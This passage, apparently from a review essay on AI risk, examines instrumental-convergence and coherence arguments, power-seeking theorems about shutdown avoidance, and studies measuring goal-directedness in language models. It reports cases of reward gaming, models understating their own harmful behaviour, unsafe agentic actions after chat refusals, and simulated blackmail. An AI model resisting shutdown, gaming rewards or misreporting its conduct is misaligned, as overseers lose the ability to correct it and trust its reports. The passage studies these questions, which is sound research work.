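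Grace replies that advanced agents will also have to compete with people who use advanced tools. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She expects agents to have the clearest advantage in quick exchanges, where consulting a tool takes too long, and a smaller one in large, slow decisions. Employers may also avoid a system whose values they can't check, even if it works well. These considerations weaken the pressure towards agency but don't remove it, and they matter least in war, finance and hacking, where speed is valuable and rivals have little choice but to respond.

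Self-modification is a different route to stronger agency. A system that repeatedly rewrites itself will either keep returning to earlier versions of itself or reach a state in which it finds nothing more to fix. Defenders of the argument expect a system in that state to closely resemble a utility maximiser, because it would want to fix any inconsistent preferences. Grace doubts that every correction has to help. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She concedes that such corrections are probably less common than helpful ones.

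The self-modification argument applies only to systems that can change their own goals and are inclined to do so. If people decide which changes to keep, as they do when they train a new model, they can also select for obedience and predictability. Neither argument establishes how far the pressure would move a system before it became dangerous, so Grace's point about unknown quantities still applies.

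### Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher David Thorstad finds a similar shift in the idea of instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- **Goal Realization:** several things, such as money or staying in operation, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
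- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In his original statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers the second claim from the first. Thorstad objects that the first is about what would help an agent achieve a goal, while the second is about what agents do, and agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

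The third claim also specifies how far the pursuit goes. Most people pursue money to some degree, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

Carlsmith's example of a billion-dollar cheque, which most people would cross a street to collect, is consistent with Thorstad's example of robbing a bank. Collecting the cheque harms nobody, so the example shows only that people take power when it is easy to get, and many would still refuse it when taking it would harm someone else. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show both that AI systems could easily take power and that they would care too little about the people they harm.

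Thorstad's distinction is sound, but his third claim may be stronger than the argument needs. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that some systems will seek power, not that a wide range of intelligent agents will. If companies run millions of copies of one model, a single flawed design could be enough. People who say that catastrophe is the default outcome need something close to Thorstad's claim, but those who say only that the risk is serious can rely on a weaker one.

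A gap in an argument also doesn't show that its conclusion is false. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the case Thorstad made in an earlier paper as mainly negative. Human scruples are weak evidence that an AI system would have any, because people acquired theirs through evolution and upbringing.

### How bad a flawed goal has to be

Defenders usually try to close the gap with what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its first premise is that people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents, meaning agents with goals that people didn't intend or don't want. Its second is that misaligned agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad objects that "misaligned" covers too much, since a system that gives slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea is misaligned but threatens no one.

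The second premise needs a much stronger meaning, and Thorstad suggests two. One is catastrophic underweighting, in which a system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. The other is rapid swamping, in which it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success at that goal would outweigh the harm. In either case, the argument has to show that developers make mistakes of a particular kind and size, not just that they make mistakes.

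The evidence of mistakes comes mostly from simple systems. Researchers rewarded one system for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. They wanted another to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, but it turned the red brick over instead. A third collected keys and ignored the chests they opened, much like the system that kept collecting shields. Thorstad accepts this evidence but expects such errors to become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied settings.

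Grace makes a related argument from image generators. They don't produce faces without noses, so a system that learns human values from many examples may not leave out anything essential either. Jenner and Treutlein reply that copying examples is different from searching for the best result. If a program searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, it finds something that isn't a face.

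The difference matters because errors can be small in every case or only on average. Let *U(s)* be the true value of an outcome *s* and *U′(s)* the value a system has learned. If they never differ by more than *ε*, the outcome with the highest *U′* has a true value at most 2*ε* below the best available. On a scale from 0 to 100, a maximum error of 1 means a loss of at most 2 points. But suppose the learned values are exactly right for all but one of a million outcomes. In that one, the system tampers with its cameras so that everything looks perfect, and the learned value is 100 when the true value is 0. The average error is only 0.0001, yet a system that searches thoroughly will choose that outcome if nothing else scores as high.

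Jenner and Treutlein think errors of this second kind are likely, because people reward what looks good to them and can't always tell when something only looks good. More varied training won't help much if the people judging it make the same mistake throughout. This is a good reason to doubt Thorstad's optimism about scale. It doesn't fully close the gap he identifies, because the camera example shows how a large error could survive training but not why the error would usually lead a system to disempower everyone.

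### What a chatbot says it would do

Thorstad's other reason for optimism is that language models understand moral reasons, so they are less likely to take a badly worded goal literally. He tested this on a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this as its only goal, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, its response rejected the idea on the grounds that its purpose was to reduce suffering and save lives.

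The answer shows that the model can recognise the flaw in the plan. This is some evidence against the worry that a future AI would cause a disaster simply because it misunderstood a request. But pessimists usually worry that a system would understand what people want and pursue something else. Typing an aim into a chatbot also doesn't reproduce the effect of rewarding a system for that aim over months of training. Thorstad named the harmful plan in the question, so the model only had to reject it.

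The answer is weak evidence of what the model would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, to predict how often they would do things such as cheat on a task or lie under pressure, then compared the predictions with the models' measured behaviour on nine sets of tests. When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04, close to zero. The models also understated their harmful behaviour by 19 percentage points on average. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave slightly better predictions than asking a model about itself.

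Refusals in conversation don't reliably carry over to actions either. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that five models, when given tools, took unsafe actions in response to 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models that do well on ordinary safety tests have sometimes resorted to blackmail when acting as agents in a simulated company.

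These tests don't show that GPT-4o would give anyone a tumour. The unsafe actions in them were far less extreme, and a model could predict its small failings badly but still be right that it would refuse to commit mass murder. But Thorstad needs evidence about how systems act on flawed goals, and an interview provides very little. A better test would put an agent in charge of a simulated research programme, reward it for fast results, and see whether it finds and takes a harmful shortcut that nobody has mentioned.

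## Whether theorems about rational choice imply dangerous agency

Grace and her critics disagree about how close useful AI systems will come to being utility maximisers, and neither side can yet measure it. Mathematics seems to offer a way to settle this without measurement. Some people have concluded from theorems about consistent choice that any sufficiently capable system will act like a utility maximiser, and some have concluded from newer theorems about power that most goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown. People on both sides accept the proofs, but they disagree about whether real AI systems meet the theorems' conditions and how much danger would follow if they did.

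### The money pump

Suppose a company has an AI agent that rents storage space. The agent prefers Leeds to Hull, Hull to York and York to Leeds. Here, preferring one city to another means only that the agent would choose it over the other and would pay £100 to switch to it. The agent starts with a unit in Leeds. A landlord offers it York instead for £100, and it accepts. It then accepts Hull for another £100, and Leeds for another £100. The agent is back in Leeds and has spent £300. Its preferences haven't changed, so the landlord can repeat the offers, and after ten rounds the company has lost £3,000.

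Philosophers call this a money pump. Each swap was an improvement by the agent's own preferences, but the agent lost money overall because those preferences formed a cycle. An agent that ranked the three towns in a fixed order would stop paying once it had its favourite.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky starts from circular preferences like these and tries to explain how anyone could know that an advanced AI would reason in probabilities when nobody has seen one. He argues that there are good reasons, beyond habit and mathematical convenience, to think about such a system in terms of probability and expected utility, because an agent that departs from them will sometimes do worse by its own standards than it could have.

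### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The storage agent breaks this axiom.
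- *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
- *Independence.* If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it had given every outcome a number, its utility, and always took the lottery with the highest expected utility. Continuity makes it possible to find these numbers. Suppose a delivery agent prefers delivering a parcel today to delivering it tomorrow, and prefers either to losing it. We can give delivery today a utility of 1 and loss a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between certain delivery tomorrow and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of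 delivery today and a 10 per cent chance of loss, then delivery tomorrow has a utility of 0.9. We can then predict other choices. An even chance of delivery today or tomorrow has an expected utility of 0.95, so the agent will choose it over a gamble with a 94 per cent chance of delivery today and a 6 per cent chance of loss, which has an expected utility of 0.94.

The theorem gives a short way to describe an agent's choices. With a hundred outcomes, listing the agent's preference between every pair would take 4,950 entries, even before including gambles. A utility function describes the same preferences with a hundred numbers. But the axioms don't limit what those numbers are, so an agent that likes losing parcels or being switched off can satisfy all four axioms.

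If an agent always knew exactly what each action would lead to, the theorem's axioms about gambles would not apply, and the agent would simply have a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be very surprising if a consistent ranking were enough to make a machine dangerous, so any argument from this theorem to catastrophe must depend mostly on other premises.

### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

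Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales for the Global Priorities Institute, lists three claims that would together let people predict the behaviour of future AI from the theorem. The claims are that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. Bales thinks all three are false.

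The argument for expecting AI to avoid exploitation is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent and will drop those that perform badly. A system that loses £300 every time it meets a certain landlord is performing badly, so the systems developers keep should be ones that nobody can exploit in this way.

This is plausible for large and obvious losses. But a system can be open to exploitation without anyone exploiting it. If no landlord makes those three offers in that order, the storage agent's circular preferences cost the company nothing, and the agent's developers have no failure to learn from. The company could also cap the loss at £100 a year by allowing the agent to move only once a year, which would leave its preferences circular.

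Yudkowsky's version of the argument is more careful than the one Bales reconstructs. He claims that if people can easily compute that a pattern of choices is wasteful, a strong enough process of improvement should remove it, so people can't predict where a very capable system will be incoherent. A system much better than people at trading should notice a money pump that people can see. But it could still be incoherent in ways that nobody has noticed or that do too little harm to be worth fixing. The claim is also about very capable systems, so it gives little guidance on how coherent a system must be to do a month's work.

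### Whether avoiding exploitation requires maximising utility

A system that nobody could money-pump might still violate one of the axioms. Bales points out that philosophers have money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but none against agents that violate continuity. Suppose a hospital's agent will not accept any risk of deleting a patient's record to get a better filing system. It would pay a penny to avoid a risk of deletion, whether that risk was 10 per cent or one in a billion. That may be a poor policy, but the agent gets what it pays for each time, so nobody has trapped it into a guaranteed loss. Bales suggests several repairs, including keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. That seems good enough for most purposes.

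Completeness is harder to repair. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputes the common claim that a theorem shows an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to choose strategies that are worse than others open to it. He argues that no such theorem exists, and that people would have discovered this if they had tried to say exactly which theorem they meant.

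His main example is an agent with incomplete preferences, which neither ranks certain pairs of options nor regards them as equally good. A woman choosing between a job in medicine and a job in music may have no preference between them, even if the medical salary rises by £1,000. If she regarded the two jobs as equally good, the extra £1,000 would make her prefer medicine.

The standard money pump against her starts with an offer of the medical job at £51,000. Someone offers to swap it for the music job, and since she has no preference between the two, she may agree. He then offers to swap the music job for the same medical job at £50,000. Again she has no preference and may agree. If she does, she ends up with an offer she likes less than the one she started with.

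The money pump relies on trades that she is permitted but not required to make. Thornley answers that she can follow a rule never to choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the medical job at £51,000, she refuses it at £50,000 and keeps the music job. She has lost nothing by her own standards, and she still has no preference between the two careers.

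This matters for safety because incomplete preferences might make an agent easier to switch off, and Thornley has since proposed designs that use them for this purpose. Suppose the museum's agent prefers copying more records to copying fewer when it compares two futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but has no preference between any future in which it runs for an hour and any in which it runs for a week. It can work hard for as long as it runs and still have no reason to give up any records to make the run longer. If all capable systems had to have complete preferences, no capable system could be built this way.

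The best reply to Thornley is that agents with incomplete preferences miss gains they could secure by committing in advance. Such an agent behaves rather like a committee of two that acts only when both members agree. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two offers the committee receives. One offer gives the first member 10 points and takes 1 point from the second, and the other does the reverse. If the committee waits, one member will veto whichever offer arrives, but if it commits today to accepting either, each member can expect to gain 4.5 points ((10 − 1) / 2). Both members therefore have a reason to commit, and a committee that made enough such bargains would act as if it maximised the sum of its members' points.

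Nobody has exploited the committee, so this doesn't vindicate the theorem Thornley was attacking. But it shows that an agent may lose out by keeping incomplete preferences, and might gradually abandon them if it can foresee its choices and bind itself. The developers of a shutdownable agent would have to make sure that it didn't strike such a bargain between long runs and short ones.

### What it would mean to be a utility maximiser

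Even if every capable system did maximise some utility function, people might learn very little from knowing it. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let *h* be everything that has happened to the robot so far and *a* the action it takes next, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if *a* is what this robot does after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

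The robot scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so it is a perfect utility maximiser. The same construction works for a thermostat, a falling rock or a chess program that always resigns. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence rules out no behaviour and therefore can't require goal-directed behaviour.

It even allows the storage agent to count as rational. Perhaps the agent values a history in which it moves from Leeds to York to Hull and back, and paid the landlord £300 for that. Nobody could refute this by watching the agent move.

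Shah's point also means that an obedient system can be perfectly coherent. The museum's agent could have a utility function that equals the number of records it copies if it has always stopped when told to and used only its own password, and zero otherwise. Such an agent satisfies all four axioms. It would be very good at copying records and would have no reason to use the old administrator password in the settings file.

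Many people think the twitching robot example is a cheat. The robot's utility function is just a record of its behaviour with a 1 next to each entry, so it's as long as the behaviour and can't predict anything an observer hasn't already recorded. The theorem becomes informative when the utility function has to be about something simpler, such as the final state of the world. Then the storage agent's circle is a mistake again, because the agent ends up back in the same town with less money.

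Defenders of the coherence argument say that training will supply this restriction. Developers who use reinforcement learning mostly score results, and a system that goes in circles scores worse than one that goes straight to the target. Training would therefore remove a preference for going in circles long before deployment. This is a good reply, and it fits what developers have been doing since 2024.

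But that claim is about training, so it needs evidence about training. Developers can also score how an agent gets its results, for example by marking the museum's agent down whenever it uses someone else's password. An agent that learns this lesson properly will care about more than the final state of the catalogue. It may not, for the reasons Carlsmith and others give, but that is a dispute about how well training works, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has no bearing on it.

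### Where the pressure towards coherence leads

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that coherence doesn't logically require a system to have goals. But she suggested that it still pushes a system that already has some preferences toward goal-directed behavior, since conflicts among those preferences keep the system from satisfying some of them.

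By the following year Grace was less sure where the pressure would end, as her fruit example shows. It's possible to follow that example further. The system begins with

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples,

and a trader can take three pence a round from it if it pays a penny for each improvement and makes equal swaps for nothing. After the repair Grace described, which sets oranges equal to pears, the trader still gets two pence. If the system goes on in the same way and sets pears equal to apples, he gets one. If it finally sets apples equal to bananas, he gets nothing, because the system no longer cares which fruit it has.

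So this series of repairs makes the system coherent and completely indifferent. If the same system had instead reversed its preference for pears over apples, that single repair would also have made it coherent, giving it a consistent ranking with apples at the top, and it might have become a very determined collector of apples.

A system whose repairs depend on success at some task is more likely to end up like the apple collector, because a system indifferent to outcomes wouldn't get the task done. The coherence theorems therefore have a modest role in the case for danger. If a system already has preferences about outcomes in the world, and it or its developers keep fixing the inconsistencies that keep it from achieving the outcomes it prefers, it will come to look more like a utility maximiser. This helps explain how a vague goal could become more precise over time, but not why the system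 would have the goal or why the goal would leave out obedience.

### A theorem about power

In *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues asked what the best course of action would be for most of the goals a system could have, rather than whether it will have goals. Rohin Shah was a co-author, so someone can doubt coherence theorems and still be interested in this one.

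A small example shows how the model works. A warehouse robot can switch itself off for good or drive to the loading bay. From the bay, it can stay there, or move to the workshop or the yard and stay there. So switching off leads to one final state, and staying on leaves three possible. Each state is assigned a random reward between 0 and 1, which the robot collects for every minute it spends there. A patient robot cares about where it will end up, so it heads for the state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four.

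The figure depends on how patient the robot is. If the robot discounts each further minute by a factor *γ*, where 0 ≤ *γ* < 1, the chance that staying on is optimal is 1/2 + *γ*/4. With *γ* at 0.9 the chance is 72.5 per cent. With *γ* at 0 it is only 50 per cent, because the robot then looks just one minute ahead and compares the off state with the bay. The figure also depends on the number of options. If staying on led to 999 final states, a very patient robot would stay on in nearly 999 cases out of 1,000.

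Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and count the ways of assigning them to the states, so the rewards don't need to be evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, there are 24 ways to assign them, and the 3 falls on the off state in only six. When they say that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that it holds for most of these assignments.

They define the power of a state *s* as

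Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

*R(s)* is the reward for being in the state now, and *V\** is the total discounted reward the robot would collect from there if it acted perfectly. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because power concerns the future, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. E is the average over the possible rewards. The off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward, and the bay has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

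As Thorstad presents them, the results require a finite number of states, rewards that depend only on the current state, and a system that acts optimally. The futures open to the robot after one choice must also include a relabelled copy of the futures open to it after the other. The robot's bay meets this condition because staying in the bay for ever is the same as staying off for ever, except for the name of the state. Under these conditions, for any discount factor, the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. If the robot can reach the states behind each choice only by making that choice, choosing the larger set is also optimal at least as often as choosing the smaller one.

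Shutdown does badly under these conditions because it is usually a single state that leads only to itself. Turner and colleagues concluded that systems of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured that optimal policies that weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the present tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

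Thorstad objects that a theorem about shutdown does not by itself show that a system would disempower humanity. People usually worry about shutdown because they might want to stop a system that is already trying to take over, and the theorem doesn't show that a system would try. The robot in the bay has more "power" in the technical sense than the robot that is off, but it hasn't taken anything from anyone. Having more options open would also help a system that wanted to save whales.

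He also describes a way to exploit the theorem. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The system can move between these states but can never leave the network. With nine of these states and the same three places in the warehouse, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve. The theorem then implies that most patient robots will enter Dreamland.

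Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. They can accept the conclusion, in which case developers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or they can reply that a clever system would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them alike. The reply is surely right, but it means that we can infer little about what a system will do from the number of states. Somebody has to decide what counts as a separate state, and the mathematics provides no rule for deciding.

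A defender could answer that the outside world contains more variety than a machine's internal states, and that developers train systems on tasks in the outside world, so the systems' goals will concern that world. This sensible answer replaces the counting argument with one about what training teaches a system to care about.

Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. If his options also include blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling the numbers would make him a criminal of some kind. But his decency isn't a matter of luck, and having more criminal options doesn't make him more likely to attack her, because the process that gave him his values depended partly on what robbery and help are. Thorstad thinks the same would be true of an intelligent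 system whose training was reasonable, even if far from perfect.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* uses a similar argument and reaches a mixed conclusion. According to Thorstad, Gallow agrees that very intelligent agents may tend to favour choices that keep their options open, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. Taking over could also close off options, because a world without other agents in charge of their own lives offers fewer kinds of interaction. And an agent can prefer a choice that leaves options open without working to keep them open, just as the robot may prefer the bay to the off state but do nothing to barricade the door.

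Bales and colleagues criticize Gallow's negative results for assuming that an AI system's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Turner's positive results have the same weakness, since safety depends, as Goertzel said, on the goals that real systems develop.

### Trained systems and random rewards

A little training might make the robot much less likely to stay on. Suppose its developers teach it to value the off state at 0.9 whenever somebody asks it to stop, and leave the other three values to chance. A patient robot will then stay on only if at least one of the three is above 0.9, which happens in about 27 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9³), compared with 75 per cent before. This effect weakens as the number of options grows. With a hundred other states, the chance that the robot chooses the off state is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰).

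Both figures assume that the robot's values for different states are independent. If training works by general lessons, the values will be connected. A robot that learns to give a low value to ignoring its operator in the bay may also give a low value to ignoring her in the yard and everywhere else, so that one lesson lowers a hundred values at once. But a system sometimes learns the wrong general lesson, as did the one that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and then a hundred values could be wrong together.

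In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to account for training. They consider only the goals that fit the rewards a system received in training and assume that it learns one of those. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the system is still likely to avoid shutdown when given the chance in a new situation. This models an AI system better than random rewards do, and it's the strongest reply to Thorstad's complaint about shuffling. But it still treats the choice among the goals that fit training as random, so it doesn't show how far what a system learns about shutdown in training carries over to new situations.

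Real systems don't act optimally either, but this gap is probably less serious. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in a 2022 sequel that similar results hold for many suboptimal ways of making decisions, as long as people can direct the system at a wide range of targets by changing its settings. Language models seem to fit that description fairly well, since a user can give them a new task by typing a new prompt. But the result again concerns most settings, and developers choose theirs with some care.

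The power theorems therefore state precisely one part of Bostrom's informal argument, the claim that keeping one's options open helps with a wide range of goals. They also show more clearly than the informal version how quickly this effect grows with a system's patience and with the number of outcomes it values independently. A robot that has three places to go and has been trained to accept shutdown is mostly safe, but one that values a hundred outcomes independently almost certainly isn't. Researchers could look for this difference in real systems by training a model to accept shutdown in some settings and then giving it a reason to refuse in many very different ones.

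## How consistently present AI systems pursue goals

The theorems about coherence and power don't establish how steadily language models pursue a goal. Researchers have started to measure this, but they don't all measure the same thing. An *assigned goal* is one that a user or developer gives a system for a particular task, usually in its prompt. A *persistent goal* is one that a system keeps pursuing from task to task, whatever its prompt says. The museum's agent had the assigned goal of moving the catalogue. If it had also gathered passwords in every other job, that would have been evidence of a persistent goal.

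A persistent goal is more worrying than an assigned one because a user can't remove it by typing a new prompt. But an assigned goal can also be dangerous if the system won't drop it when told to. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, points out that the field still needs precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that people could use to measure an AI system. For now, each group of researchers uses its own definitions.

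### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. On their definition, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it is trying to bring the outcome about predicts its behaviour better than random guessing does. For a policy *π* (a rule that gives the probability of each action) and a utility function *U*, their measure is

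MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each one, *d* is the action it takes, *s* is what it can observe and *n* is the number of actions open to it. E is the average over what the system actually does. Each *π′* is a prediction of how something pursuing *U* with a certain degree of success would act, assuming nothing else about it. MEG is short for maximum entropy goal-directedness, so named because the prediction that assumes least is the one with the highest entropy, or randomness.

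Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and moves either towards it or away. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the predicted chance that the mouse moves towards the cheese is

q = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where *β* is how reliably it pursues cheese. If the mouse actually moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is also 80 per cent, with *β* = log 2. The average log-probability of that prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, while a coin toss gets −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, and one that moved at random would get 0. A mouse that always ran away would also get 0.69, since its behaviour is just as closely tied to the cheese.

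This measure avoids the problem of Shah's twitching robot, which maximises a utility function that merely lists its own movements. MacDermott and colleagues consider only goals about chosen outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the system's own actions. Somebody therefore has to choose the outcomes. A language model's output consists of its own actions, so measuring its goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal very little. If a system is pursuing something nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

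The researchers tested the measure on simple programs moving around a small grid. Scores fell as the programs acted more randomly. They also fell as the target area grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a program was trying to reach it. The method can search for an unknown goal as well as test a known one, so it could in principle detect a persistent goal. But it requires running many alternative policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for a large system.

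### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

A system can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't apply the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀),

where *R* is the model's average score, *R₀* is the score from acting at random, and *R\** is the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and a model that measures blocks as well as this one can should manage 18. If the model's tower is 17 centimetres high, its goal-directedness is two thirds. A clumsy model can get the full score of 1 by doing its best.

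To estimate *R\**, the researchers tested each ability separately and simulated how well the model would do if it combined them properly. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave a slightly different reading each time. In another, it had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

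A study in spring 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, meaning that they didn't fully use their abilities to pursue the goal they were given, even though no main task involved more than five blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before building the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the full score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities would have allowed.

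The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the models themselves. Ability did not predict the ranking well. For example, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when building was part of a bigger task.

Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of an assigned goal. They acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurements. A low score could therefore reflect weak pursuit of the assigned goal or steady pursuit of another. They also had trouble testing models trained to reason at length, because these models often made up the environment's replies.

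### What researchers find inside the models

Behaviour can also mislead because a model may misread its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square.

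The model made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. Such a habit slightly resembles a persistent goal, because it carries over from one maze to another without being assigned, but moving towards keys out of habit is very different from planning to get them.

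The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares on the map correctly, and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the map recovered from the model's internal activity. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from failing to pursue the goal. But an open grid often offers two equally good moves, so some mistakes will be correct on an inaccurate map by chance. Changing the activity at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so the researchers could not show that the model was using the recovered map to choose them.

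Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found stronger evidence of cause and effect. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write short programs with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found that the activity of 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing, indicated the next step. A readout of these heads, taken three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began to write the step, matched it more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers copied the activity into a half-written program in another language, the model usually wrote the same step there in different code.

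A person can keep an intention in mind until they have acted on it. The design of a language model makes this difficult, because information has to pass through one of a limited number of layers each time it moves to later text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead repeatedly works out its goal from the instructions and the code written so far. To support this, they changed what 122 attention heads read from the instructions while the model was partway through a step, and the model switched to a different step. Other parts of the model can also do this work, since disabling those 122 heads left its performance mostly intact, while disabling 250 reduced it sharply.

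If larger models work the same way, an operator could change an assigned goal by changing the text the model reads, and so could anyone else who can add to that text. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a conceptual paper, describes this as a weakness that makes safety goals easy to displace. Models could still have persistent goals, because training could leave a tendency in a model's parameters that affects how it reads every prompt.

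### Keeping a goal under pressure

Tests of "goal drift" measure whether an agent keeps an assigned goal over a long task. *Technical Report* (2025) gave language-model agents the overall goal of minimising emissions but had them first pursue profit, then tested whether they returned to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so almost completely, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. Every other agent drifted substantially.

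This test comes closer than most to the danger in the museum example, since an agent fails it by carrying on with a goal it should have dropped. But the agent may simply be imitating its own earlier behaviour. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) supports that explanation. In a stock-trading simulation, recent agents kept to the goal of maximising a hedge fund's profits even under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers gave them a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too. The paper also points out that drift has offered some protection, because a system that can't keep to a goal for long will struggle to carry out a long deception.

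### Preferences that nobody assigned

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to measuring persistent goals. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made them choose the one they preferred. They then tested how well a utility function could describe the choices. Because models sometimes answer differently when asked again, each outcome had an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²*. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* was

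P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

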